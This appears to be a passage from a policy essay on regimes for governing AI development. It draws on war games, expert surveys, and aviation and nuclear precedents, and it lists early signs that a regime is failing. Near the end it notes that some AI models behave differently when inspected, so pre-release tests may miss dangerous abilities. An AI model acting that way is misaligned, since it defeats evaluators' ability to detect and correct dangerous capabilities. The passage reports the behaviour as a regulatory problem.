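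Supporters of light regulation must believe that alignment is fairly easy and that defensive technology will keep up with attacks as powerful AI spreads. Barnett and Scher doubt the second point, because biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against and threats of retaliation do not deter suicide terrorists. They also expect governments to step in once AI affects the balance of power, so light regulation might not last. But they note that it alarms China less than a military project would. Others add that it spreads power more widely, though Barnett and Scher consider its overall effect on power unclear.

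Supporters of deterrence through threats of sabotage must believe that states could find a rival's project and disable it in time. Each project's security would have to keep out criminals but not a rival's spies. Each attack could also teach the victim how to stop the next one, until no method of sabotage worked. And even if neither country feared the other, both might rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons.

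The table has no row for an intermediate regime. The closest match is one possible outcome of light regulation, in which the United States and China slowly build stronger AI while monitoring each other. Barnett and Scher object that no agreement can currently ban misaligned AI while allowing AI to become more capable, because nobody can reliably tell which systems are misaligned. Supporters of an intermediate regime must therefore believe that alignment is hard enough for extra time to matter, but not so hard that a few more years of careful work would fail. They must also believe that regulators will recognise a dangerous model before a developer finishes it.

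The two sides could agree on building an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technology governments would need to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere if they decided to. Barnett and Scher call for this rather than an immediate halt. An intermediate regime with an Off Switch could still stop dangerous AI projects if its supporters turned out to be wrong about alignment. An authoritarian government could also use the Off Switch, so several countries would need to share control of it.

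### What war games can tell us

War games let officials rehearse decisions they have never had to make. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, describes six runs of a game about a race to AGI. Players learned that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then said it had reached AGI and asked for government support.

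The players' advice largely followed from what they already believed. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured an aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures.

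The game can't show which of these beliefs is correct, but it suggests that a few people's assumptions at the time could decide whether a regime survives a crisis. Players also had to judge technical claims from both China and the company, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

European officials played a game that comes closer to testing an intermediate regime. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model from a developer that the government had funded. Acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials had no independent way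 to assess the model, so they relied on the developer's account of the model's risks. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a crisis, because nobody had set a threshold beforehand.

In the second part of the game, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards, and anyone could download its weights. Any influence the government had over the first developer no longer helped. A regime that covers only some developers could fail in the same way.

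Girven counts 52 runs of such games at RAND in a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, or about 13 players in each two-hour session. That averages fewer than six runs per scenario, and the designers choose which crisis the players face. The results can reveal weaknesses in a plan, but they can't be used to estimate the chance of collapse, which the stability test requires.

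### What surveys can tell us

Surveys produce probabilities, but the answers vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. In the paper's own survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which worded the question slightly differently, the mean was 50.5 per cent. People who attend a talk on AI risk are likely to be more worried than most.

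Individual researchers' answers to the 2023 question about existential risk from AI ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). That paper put the same question to 241 language models, which answered 10 per cent. The models learned from human writing, so their answer isn't an independent check.

Wording can substantially change the results of expert surveys, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that participants may not be typical. Opinions also shift quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date by which researchers saw an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047.

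*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 per cent. The experts may not have meant anything so extreme, because many of the risks overlap, and a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

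None of these surveys asked how the danger would differ between a closed project, unrestrained competition and an intermediate regime. A better survey would ask each expert to fill in every cell of the comparison table and estimate each regime's chance of collapse. An expert who gives high numbers for one regime would probably give high numbers for all of them, so the differences between regimes might be more reliable than the totals.

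The European experts in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) rated the chance of robust global AI governance by the end of the decade as middling.

### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Aviation is the most encouraging precedent for private development under public rules. Large American passenger airlines went nearly 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. Competing companies built and flew the aircraft, while the government certified them and investigated accidents. Since the 1970s, pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which shares the lessons without punishing anyone.

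The same system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and the regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An AI regime that depended on developers' assessments of their own models would have the same weakness.

Nuclear power shows why a regulator needs independence and why incident reports have to reach the right people. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress separated those jobs in 1974. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the signs and cut off cooling water, but they recovered in time. Nobody had warned the operators at Three Mile Island about this incident when they made a similar mistake in 1979, and part of the reactor core melted.

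Belfield gives one reason to think AI might be easier to regulate than nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. But the international system for nuclear energy took decades to build.

These industries learned from accidents that people survived, but a regulator may get only one chance with superintelligence. Unlike aircraft, some AI models also behave differently when they are being inspected. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that tests before release may therefore miss dangerous abilities. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

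### Early signs that a regime is failing

A few years without a catastrophe would say little about whether a regime was working. Even if the risk were 10 per cent a year, there would be a 73 per cent chance of getting through three years unharmed. Regulators need signs that appear sooner, and these would be reasonable ones to watch:

- Victims, journalists or rival companies discover most incidents before the responsible developer reports them.
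- Developers take longer to stop a model after an alarm.
- Audits never delay a training run or a release. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that independent audits often decay into "performative compliance".
- Auditors rely on the same AI models as the developers they are checking, so both are likely to miss the same faults.
- Evaluators lose access to internal models, or learn about new ones only after staff have begun to use them.
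- Companies or governments relax a safeguard and give a rival's progress as the reason.
- Foreign developers quickly reproduce methods that domestic scientists are not allowed to see.
- Inspectors can't account for a growing share of new chips.

Some of these signs are ambiguous. Fewer incident reports could mean safer models or more concealment, and a company that knows which figures matter can make them look better. Random inspections and protected reports from staff would help to tell the difference.

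Governments should decide in advance how they will respond. The officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercises wanted thresholds agreed before a crisis. They also wanted international arrangements that could start work quickly, because negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun. A sensible first response would be to lower the permitted pace until someone had found and fixed the problem. Abandoning the regime at the first sign of cheating would bring about the disorderly race it was meant to prevent.
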